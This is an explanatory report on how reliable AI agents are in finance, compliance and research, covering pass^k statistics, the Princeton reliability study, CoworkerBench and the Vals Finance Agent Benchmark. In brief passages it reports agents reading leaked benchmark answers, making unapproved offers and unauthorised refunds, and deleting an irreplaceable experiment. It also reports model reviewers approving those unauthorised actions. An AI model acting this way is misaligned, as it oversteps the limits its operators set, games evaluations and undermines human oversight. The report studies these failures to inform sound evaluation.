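# Evidence on the reliability of AI agents in finance, compliance and professional research

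## What reliability means for an agent doing regulated work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as search, spreadsheets or a company's own systems. Companies now sell and use agents for regulated work, such as analysing securities, closing money-laundering alerts, keeping accounts and researching regulations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. It is still unclear what evidence would justify relying on such an agent, and how much of it exists.

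A bank weighing a loan to a manufacturer might use an agent to prepare the credit memo. The agent opens the manufacturer's annual reports, copies revenue, debt and interest figures into a spreadsheet, calculates ratios, and drafts a memo covering the borrower's finances, the purpose of the loan, the collateral and the main risks, with a recommendation. The memo influences whether the bank lends and at what price, and it has to stand up to regulatory scrutiny long after the approval, as Modi (2025) notes in *Auto-Generating Credit Memos with AI*.

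Regulated work involves obligations beyond the document itself. A named person or firm is accountable for the memo, regardless of who or what drafted it. The bank must keep records, which should form an audit trail complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what the agent did and what evidence it used. Some errors also break the law, such as failing to report suspicious transactions or filing a false return, and correcting a spreadsheet does not undo them. Hsu and colleagues class regulatory filings as irreversible actions with legal effect.

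An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and limits. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a deployment is an agent as one institution uses it, with a given model, harness, data and permissions. Hsu and colleagues argue that the deployment is what should be assessed, because a product with read-only access to a test system carries a different risk from the same product with credentials for live accounts. A good result for a model or product therefore does not show that a particular bank's deployment of it is reliable.

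### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of tasks or criteria an agent gets right, averaged over runs. Reliability is the extent to which it performs acceptably every time, even when conditions change, and fails only in recognisable and limited ways. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long made this distinction. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They note that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits.

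Suppose two agents each produce an acceptable memo 75% of the time. Agent A always fails with one kind of borrower, say those with foreign subsidiaries, who make up a quarter of the total, and always succeeds with the rest. Agent B has a 75% chance of success with every borrower. A bank can learn where Agent A fails and give those borrowers to a human analyst, but somebody has to check every memo Agent B writes.

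Two statistics separate these agents. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a particular task on a single run. If the runs of each task are independent, then for k runs:

pass@k = the mean over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the mean over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k runs. It comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, is the share solved in all k runs. Over three runs, Agent A scores 75% on both measures, while Agent B scores 98% on pass@3 and 42% on pass^3. A vendor that reported only pass@3 would make Agent B look nearly perfect, but several attempts are useful to a bank only if someone can tell which draft is good.

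The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time is easy to find in current tests. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of three attempts for 26 of 48 tasks, and in all three attempts for 15.

The formulas average over tasks last because raising an agent's overall accuracy to the power k assumes that every task is equally hard, which is seldom true. In 2024 Yao and colleagues measured about 61% for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on single runs of their retail tasks, and a little under 25% for success on all eight runs. This shortcut would have predicted 2%. The agent was handling some tasks dependably and repeatedly failing at others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that when pass^k is far above the shortcut's prediction, the runs share something and should not be counted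 as independent trials.

Repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Having an agent write a memo three times and comparing the drafts is therefore a weaker check than it looks, because an agent that misreads a certain kind of footnote may well misread it in all three.

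Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Good calibration would let the bank's reviewers spend their time on the memos most likely to be wrong.

### How errors build up over a task

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a ten-step memo with every step right in about 82% of runs (0.98^10), assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them. For a fifty-step memo, the figure is about 36%.

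In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's data on software and research tasks fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. On that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks of under a minute. Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) a reanalysis in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. Ord also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ twentyfold on the length of task an agent can do with 99% success. The falling rate is also in doubt, because Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The length of task an agent can do at 99% therefore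 has to be measured directly, and METR acknowledges in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that its test set was too small to do this even at 95%.

When errors cluster in the same runs, more memos are error-free, but the flawed ones are much worse. If each of the ten steps is right 98% of the time on average, the share of flawless runs cannot fall below 80%, and it rises towards 98% as errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that in software and computer-use tasks a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In the credit memo, a debt figure from the wrong year would carry into every ratio that uses it. The ratios would be consistent with one another, so a reviewer who checked only for consistency would miss the error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*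 (2026) describes this pattern in long analytical tasks, where agents reuse a faulty intermediate table as if it were correct.

However, agents can correct some of their own mistakes, which raises their success rate. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. In the runs where agents made a mistake, they still solved the task 30.5% of the time and never detected the mistake 38.5% of the time. If the same recovery rate held for the ten-step memo, its success rate would rise from 82% to about 87%.

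Agents' ability to recover from errors might not carry over to regulated work, because recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. A programming agent that breaks something often gets an error message. A debt figure from the wrong year produces no error message unless someone has built a check that compares the spreadsheet with the filing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that without outside feedback, models that review their own reasoning do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so.

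The information needed for such a check is often already available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes. It does suggest that an independent check would have helped many of these runs more than further research.

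### Error rates, sample sizes and severity

Suppose the bank tests its agent on n randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper 95% bound on the error rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for n above 30.

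About 300 cases without an error are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 are enough to claim it is below 0.1%. One error among the 300 raises the upper bound on the error rate to roughly 1.6%. On a test of 48 tasks, an agent could get a perfect score and still have an error rate of about 6%.

These numbers are large compared with what high-stakes work may require. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the Princeton research, says unpredictable errors would stop mattering in autonomous high-stakes work at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 cases without a single error. The account accepts lower accuracy where a person reviews the output, though how much lower depends on the quality of the review.

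The rule also has conditions that a hurried test will violate. The cases must be a random sample of the work the agent will do, and they must be marked correctly. Running each of 100 loans three times does not give 300 independent cases, because runs of the same task agree strongly. If serious errors arise only in rare cases, as in alert screening, only those cases count towards n. Changing the model or harness can mean starting the count again.

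A low error rate would still not be enough, because some errors do far more harm than others. A misspelt director's name and an omitted loan default each count as one error. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's violations of set constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, by multiplying their frequency by their average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On that scale, low-severity violations in 4% of tasks score the same as high-severity ones in 1%, though few banks would consider them equally bad. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Hsu and colleagues go further and propose minimum conditions that an agent must meet however good its average is.

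An agent can also cause harm while completing a task successfully. Rahman and colleagues describe a test that scored a run as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment after running out of disk space while building a piece of software.

### Kinds of evidence

A bank deciding whether to use the credit memo agent could draw on five kinds of evidence, ordered here roughly by how close they are to real use.

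Vendor statements are the easiest evidence to obtain. Evalueserve's *Global Bank Uses AI Agents to Automate Credit Memo Creation* reports a 30–40% reduction in manual effort for first drafts. That figure is useful for budgeting, but it measures labour, and no one can derive an error rate from it. A vendor can credibly document what its product does and how it works, but it cannot know how the product will behave with a particular bank's data and permissions, and it has an interest in the sale.

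A public benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and marks the answers in the same way, so agents can be compared and their results are harder to exaggerate. But scores also depend on how the test is built and run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that computing resources alone moved results on one coding benchmark by 6 percentage points. Another Anthropic article, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a model whose score on a different benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the tasks and marking and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Any borrowers in a benchmark's tasks will also be different from the bank's own.

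Testing the agent on the buyer's own cases removes that last problem. The bank could take 300 closed loan files, run them through the deployment it plans to use, and have credit officers mark the memos without knowing who wrote them. The test would then include the bank's own documents, harness and permissions. However, old files may not resemble next year's loans, and the original memos may contain mistakes if the bank uses them as the answer key. Expert marking is also slow and expensive, which keeps samples well below the sizes the 3/n rule requires.

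Only live work shows what happens when real staff use the agent under real deadlines. Logs don't contain the correct answers, so to measure the error rate, an auditor has to take a random sample of finished memos and redo the work from the filings. The sample has to include memos that nobody questioned, or the audit will miss false negatives, the cases that someone should have flagged but didn't. The drawback is that the bank may have already made the loan by the time the audit finds an error.

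Independent validation is testing by people who neither built nor sell the system and do not gain from its approval. This avoids conflicts of interest, but how closely the testing reflects real use depends on the testers' access. An outside assessor who audits live memos inside the bank can supply stronger evidence than any of the other kinds, while one who reruns a public benchmark only confirms the score. Either way, the finding applies only to the configuration tested, at the time of the test. Hsu and colleagues propose that a model update, a new tool or wider credentials could narrow or void it.

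## The same agent tested repeatedly: the Princeton study and CoworkerBench

Most benchmark scores come from a single run of each task, so they cannot show whether an agent would succeed again. Two studies from 2026 repeated every task. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated office work. Neither study covers credit or investment work, but some of the mistakes they found, such as wrong refunds and unapproved promises, would matter in any regulated firm.

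### How the Princeton study measures reliability

The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, worked through two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, is a general test of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with a short factual answer. The second is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

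The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They scored the results with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail together |
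| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether successful runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether successful runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well accuracy holds up when data formats and tool names change |
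| Robustness | Prompt | How well accuracy holds up when the wording of the instructions changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far stated confidence is from the actual result, task by task |
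| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Agent A from the previous section, which fails only with one kind of borrower, would score 1. Agent B, which has a 75% chance of success on every task, would average about 0.40 with five runs per task.

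This formula corrects an earlier version. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that updates the results, the original formula gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. The outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first reported were therefore, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

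The robustness metrics divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, the overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it uses only the Brier score to measure predictability.

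The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. Repeated runs still differed, because rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the provider's servers also affect the output. A bank therefore cannot make an agent fully repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

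Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved rapidly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. The figures below come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Tasks | Models compared | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 |
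| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 |

Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the tracker provides no evidence on the latest models.

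Accuracy and the reliability score use different scales, so a 24-percentage-point rise in accuracy is not directly comparable to a 0.04 rise in reliability. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each newer model removed on each measure. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as 2.5 Pro but closed less than a fifth of the gap to perfect reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 made 48% fewer errors than GPT-5.2 and closed 42% of the reliability gap. Reliability therefore improved much less than accuracy on GAIA's open-ended questions, but only slightly less on τ-bench's more structured airline tasks.

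Part of the lag comes from how the score is calculated. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is already above 0.9 for most models, so it has little room to rise. The test of tool failures was also mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but the code printed in their paper retries each failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. If the tests ran that code, a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

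Predictability has the opposite problem, because it rises with accuracy even if the agent's confidence is no lower when its answers are wrong. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. In the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for predictability on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 80.8% and a discrimination score of 0.52, which is close to guessing.

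Outcome consistency counts repeated failure the same as repeated success. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, scores 0.80, while the most accurate scores 0.85. A firm would care more about how many tasks succeed every time, which can be estimated from the published figures. Princeton's percentages for the 26 airline tasks fit three runs of each task, not the five described in the paper. For example, 79.5% is 62 out of 78 runs. If there were three runs, the number of tasks on which all three agreed rose only from 20 with GPT-5.2 to 21 with GPT-5.5. But the number on which all three succeeded rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19, while the number on which all three failed fell.

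By a similar calculation, the chance that two runs of the same GAIA task both succeed is about 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for 3.1 Pro. The rate of repeated success has therefore kept up with accuracy in these comparisons, though the airline set is so small that one task accounts for nearly four percentage points.

Agents lag most clearly in recognising their own mistakes. On GAIA, the score for this ability, called discrimination, fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.72 for 3.1 Pro and 0.57 for 3.5 Flash. If a bank used an agent with a score of 0.57 and sent only the low-confidence credit memos to a reviewer, the agent's confidence would be little help in picking out the memos with mistakes.

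Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that agents will become consistent once they are accurate enough. They accept that an agent that is always right is also consistent, but think current agents are too far from that point for it to help. The arithmetic supports them. If runs are independent, pass^3 lies between the cube of an agent's accuracy and the accuracy itself. At 99% accuracy, that means between 97% and 99%, so high accuracy nearly guarantees consistency. At 80%, about the highest average on the tracker, pass^3 could be anywhere from 51% to 80%. Benchmark accuracy can also fall when the wording changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14% of its accuracy on GAIA when the questions were rephrased.

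### Wrong refunds and wrong answer keys

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules. The rules required the agent to make only authorised changes to bookings, charge and refund the correct amounts, check the customer's identity, and follow airline policy even when customers tried to talk it out of doing so. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model. Newer models generally broke fewer rules, but GPT-5.5 broke at least one in about 6% of tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. With so few tasks, that difference means little, but the results don't show that the large gain in accuracy made rule-breaking rarer.

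Some apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks after another team found problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give one model's results before and after the change. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 67.7%. Predictability rose from 0.65 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.70.

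Overall reliability rose from 0.76 to 0.81, a gain as large as the one Google's models made on the cleaned tasks in eleven months. Part of the rise may have come from a change in difficulty, since the researchers removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them.

The harness also had faults. The Princeton researchers found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, or look the answers up on websites that had copied them, which inflated their scores. Agents also failed every task involving an Excel file because the harness lacked a piece of software, which made them look worse than they were. The researchers have since fixed these problems.

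A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended the paper but questioned the equal weighting of the metrics. In financial services, harmful errors and broken rules are far more expensive than variation in computing costs. This objection is serious for a bank because the overall score leaves out safety and so doesn't count wrong refunds. The reviewer also pointed out that both test sets are general-purpose, that self-reported confidence is a weak basis for predictability, and that nobody had established how reliable the LLM judge was. Finally, the reviewer was concerned that correlated metrics might count the same property twice. A related problem is that the Brier score depends on accuracy.

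### CoworkerBench

CoworkerBench, published in November 2026, has results for several models too new for the Princeton tracker. Its lead author works at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made training and test data. Each agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and several colleagues. The tasks are technically easy, but the hard part is knowing what needs approval, what is confidential and when to wait for someone else. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays the colleagues and marks the runs. The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, about 29% of which forbid an action, and a run passes only if the agent passes every check for that task.

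Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on each task. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 47 every time (50.0%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%) and another 32 only sometimes, so it solved 84.0% at least once. It never solved the remaining 15.

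In 16 of the 32 inconsistent tasks, the agent took a prohibited action in a failed run. One of these tasks puts the agent in charge of a television station's schedule on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent did everything correctly in one run, but in the other two it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it. A firm that tested the agent only once might have missed this error.

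The benchmark's figures also show how unevenly failures are spread across tasks. If the agent had the same 68.2% chance of success on every task and the runs were independent, it would succeed at least once in three runs on about 96.8% of tasks (1 − 0.318³) and in all three runs on about 31.7% (0.682³).

| | At least once in three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance on every task | 96.8% | 31.7% |
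| Astra 6.2, 94 tasks | 84.0% | 50.0% |

The observed gap is 34 percentage points, about half the 65 that would result if every task had the same chance of success. As with GPT-4o on the retail tasks in the previous section, some tasks must succeed nearly every time and others fail nearly every time. The 68.2% covers slightly more tasks than the other two figures, but this does not affect the conclusion. Each inconsistent task succeeded once or twice in three runs, so the single-run rate on the 94 tasks must be between 61% and 73%. Even at the top of that range, equal chances would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks and three successes on 38%.

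These figures probably exaggerate how often agents fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers chose the 100 tasks from 3,354 candidates and kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals working without an AI assistant fully passed just 6.2% of the workdays they attempted, though they were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. The marking, however, understates failures. Two human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94.7% of 150 runs, and in all eight disagreements the judge had passed a run that they failed.

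### Deciding which tasks to delegate

The 68.2% success rate is an average across tasks, so a firm should not read it as the agent's chance of success on each one. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 45% of tasks, always fails on 10% and succeeds half the time on the other 45%. It would then succeed on 84% of tasks at least once, 51% every time and 68% on a single run, almost exactly the observed results. Other mixtures would fit as well, but in this one the firm would need to find out which tasks belong to each group. It could delegate the tasks that always succeed and keep the ones that always fail, while a person would need to check every result on the rest.

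Three runs are too few to distinguish the tasks an agent does reliably from those it passes half the time. In this mixture, one in nine of the tasks that passed all three runs would be a task the agent passes only half the time. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate on a task is above 90%, a firm would need 29 independent runs without a failure. That is practical for a routine task that the firm will delegate thousands of times, but less so for one that comes up twice a year.

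The kind of task also helps to predict failure. Averaged over the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with the information provided, and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. They passed 61.3% of the organisational checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. On tasks with both technical and organisational checks, the technical work was entirely correct in 79% of the strongest agents' failed runs. This suggests dividing work between agents and people by action as well as by task. For example, an agent could prepare a schedule or calculate a refund, but need a person's approval before sending an offer or making a payment.

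Raising the reasoning effort would not remove the need for such limits. Barres and colleagues found that with higher effort, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. Across 15 models, a general index of capability had a correlation of only 0.30 with how well they kept confidences, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. The result for confidences rests on only 36 checks, but a firm that handles inside information would be unwise to assume that a more capable model will be more discreet.

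A firm also can't simply ask another model whether the work looks acceptable. Barres and colleagues had five models review 446 runs without seeing the checks. Four of the five each objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The models reviewed the two bad runs of the television task 30 times in total and approved them every time. In 19 of those reviews, they described the unauthorised offer and called it correct.

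## Investment research: the Vals Finance Agent Benchmark and seven identical runs

Investment analysts spend much of their time finding and interpreting figures in company filings. The Finance Agent Benchmark tests whether agents can do this for companies that file reports in the United States. Its publisher, Vals AI, also sells evaluation software, according to Sacra's *vals ai*.

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions, each with an answer, its sources and a worked solution, and a second expert reviewed each one. The simplest were about a company's revenue in a single quarter, while a harder one was about how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn each answer into a rubric, a list of criteria for marking, and checked the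 rubrics by hand. An LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's work, applied the rubrics.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average accuracy of 46.8% across the nine categories of question. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for an expert. The researchers timed the experts but did not score them, so these figures can't be used to judge whether o3 made more mistakes than an analyst would. The best score on a revised version of the benchmark had reached 64.4% by May 2026, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. The company then moved to a harder test.

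### How version 2 works

Version 2 has 927 questions, set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, 27 are public, 450 are available under licence, and 450 are private. Only the private questions count towards the published scores. An agent has two hours per question and six tools: web search, a search of EDGAR (the US securities regulator's database of company filings), a web page reader, a tool for querying saved pages, a calculator and a history of share prices.

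| Category | Typical work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Comparing results with forecasts and earlier guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summarising and comparing companies' strategies and risks | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Calculating growth rates, debt ratios and similar figures | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measuring and explaining share price movements | 79.7% |
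| Disclosure analysis | Tracking changes in what a company reports and how | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconciling standard accounting figures with a company's adjusted ones | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Valuing a company against its peers | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Analysing the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Building valuation and takeover models | 34.5% |

Some criteria in each rubric are must-pass, such as a figure on which the whole conclusion depends. An answer that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise it earns partial credit, with more weight on the more serious criteria. Vals AI also publishes a stricter score that counts only answers meeting every criterion. In the final results for version 2, dated 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, and the best result on the stricter score was 55.8%.

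Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2, with revised questions and rubrics and a new set of judges. As of late November, the highest score announced in Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* was 69.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon at 68.6%.

The version 2 scores are averages over three runs of each question, so they measure accuracy but not reliability. The questions are also mostly about facts that companies have already published, whereas investors pay for views about the future. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 86 assignments that include forecasts. The best system overall, GPT-6 Astra, scored 78.9 out of 100 on gathering and reconciling evidence but 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. On one assignment about Tesla, three systems earned every point for their supporting analysis and none for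 the forecast. A high score on Vals AI's benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence of an agent's research ability than of its investment judgement.

### The same 18 questions, seven times

Vals AI publishes a working agent with version 2 of the benchmark. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran that agent seven times on 18 of the public questions, without tuning it. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The questions have 149 criteria in total, and the agent passed 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 of them in the seven runs.

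The best and worst rounds differ by 12 percentage points. The agent searched filings through a commercial index in the first round and through the regulator's search engine in the other six, but leaving out the first round does not change the range.

The totals also understate how much the results changed. Between one round and the next, 15 to 28 criteria flipped from pass to fail or the reverse. The number of flips and the change in the total are enough to work out how many criteria flipped each way in the five pairs of rounds the researchers compared.

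| Rounds compared | Change in total | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −3 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 and 4 | +3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 and 5 | −18 | 5 | 23 |
| 5 and 6 | +11 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 and 7 | −7 | 6 | 13 |

Rounds 3 and 4 had almost the same totals, but one criterion in seven had a different result. The judge caused little of this variation. It voted three times on every criterion, and its votes split on only 12 of the 1,043.

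The published rankings can still be informative despite this variation. The seven totals have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If questions vary independently, the standard deviation for an average of three runs on 450 questions would be around half a point, or somewhat more under the must-pass rule. Gemini 4 Argon's four-point lead on version 2 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. Averaging makes only the score more stable, however, and an analyst who asks the agent a question once is still exposed to the full variation in its answers.

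The nine questions held back for testing give a better idea of what that analyst would receive. Galeone and colleagues ran each question three times, and the agent passed 63% of the criteria. It met all the must-pass criteria in only 9 of the 27 runs, so the other 18 answers would have scored zero under Vals AI's rule. It answered three of the nine questions fully correctly at least once, and two of them every time. Nine questions are too few to estimate pass^3 dependably, but they show that an agent can pass most of the criteria even when most of its answers are unusable.

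### Reading the wrong year's accounts

The agent repeatedly took figures from a filing for the wrong fiscal period. It did this for Amazon in six of the seven rounds, and for DraftKings, Lululemon and Wynn Resorts in some rounds. In one run on the test questions, it read a company's 2024 annual report even though the 2025 report was in the same list of search results.

Galeone and colleagues attribute the error to the individual run rather than the agent's configuration. That fits the results for the other three companies, but six failures in seven runs for Amazon look more like a persistent weakness. Almost any test that included the Amazon question would expose that weakness, but a single run could easily miss the intermittent errors on the other three.

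A reviewer can also easily miss this kind of mistake, because the agent has correctly copied a real figure from a real filing and cited it. Checking the number against the cited page won't reveal the error. The reviewer has to compare the period of the filing with the period in the question, which simple software could do for every figure.

### Who would have to fix the failures

Of the 27 runs on the test questions, 20 failed at least one criterion. Galeone and colleagues sorted these failures by who would have to fix them. They attributed 13 to the agent's instructions, which in a bank would be the responsibility of whoever writes the agent's policy. They attributed 3 to the agent's tools, which would be the responsibility of the engineers who maintain the platform, and 4 to the model, which would be the responsibility of the team that assesses model risk. They attributed none to the data,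 which would be the responsibility of the owners of the data sources.

The researchers attributed no failures to data because they counted a failure as a data problem only if the right material could not reach the model. When the agent could have opened the 2025 report but opened the 2024 one, they classified the failure under instructions, because an instruction to check the period might have prevented it. A bank that used other definitions could classify the same failure as a data problem.

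The figure of 13 also depends on the definitions used. Four language models reviewed the failures without seeing the original diagnosis and identified the same fault in 75 of 80 comparisons. But when they had to say which part of the system was responsible, they chose the model in 66 of 80 cases and the instructions in one. They were identifying what had made the mistake, while the researchers had assigned responsibility to whoever could fix it. To support a claim about remedies, the researchers would need evidence that better instructions prevent the failures.

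The study contains a partial test of this. An optimisation program called AloLab read the records of the 18 development questions and added rules to the agent's instructions. Some rules clarified ambiguous terms, such as whether "interest" is gross or net and whether "cash" includes money the company must keep in reserve. On those questions, the number of criteria passed rose from 109 to 130, or 14 percentage points. On the nine held-out questions, which were about other companies, the gain was 1.5 points (95% interval −5.3 to +7.2).

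Several things probably inflated the first figure. The starting score of 109 was the second lowest of the seven rounds, and the gain over their average is about 10 points. The 130 came from a single round, and the program kept that version because it had scored well. Two later versions, which kept the same rules and added another, scored 113 and 117. On a question about Target and Walmart, the rule about interest appeared to help the agent meet all 8 criteria instead of 3, but both later versions met only 3.

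The rules may also have been too specific to the questions they were based on. Either way, a firm that tunes an agent on its own past cases will probably see a larger improvement on those cases than on new ones. To measure the improvement on new cases, it would need to run both the old and the new version several times on cases that nobody used for tuning.

The result does not refute the classification of the 13, because the added rules addressed the faults in the development questions and not those in the test. But the classification is uncertain, because the only attempt to raise accuracy by improving the instructions produced no measurable gain on new questions.

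AloLab did better at cutting costs. It reduced spending on the test questions to 34% of the original, mainly by moving the reading of stored documents to a cheaper model. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which Galeone and colleagues describe as within the noise. But the interval runs from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 1.1, so a bank could not conclude from this test that the cheaper version is as accurate.

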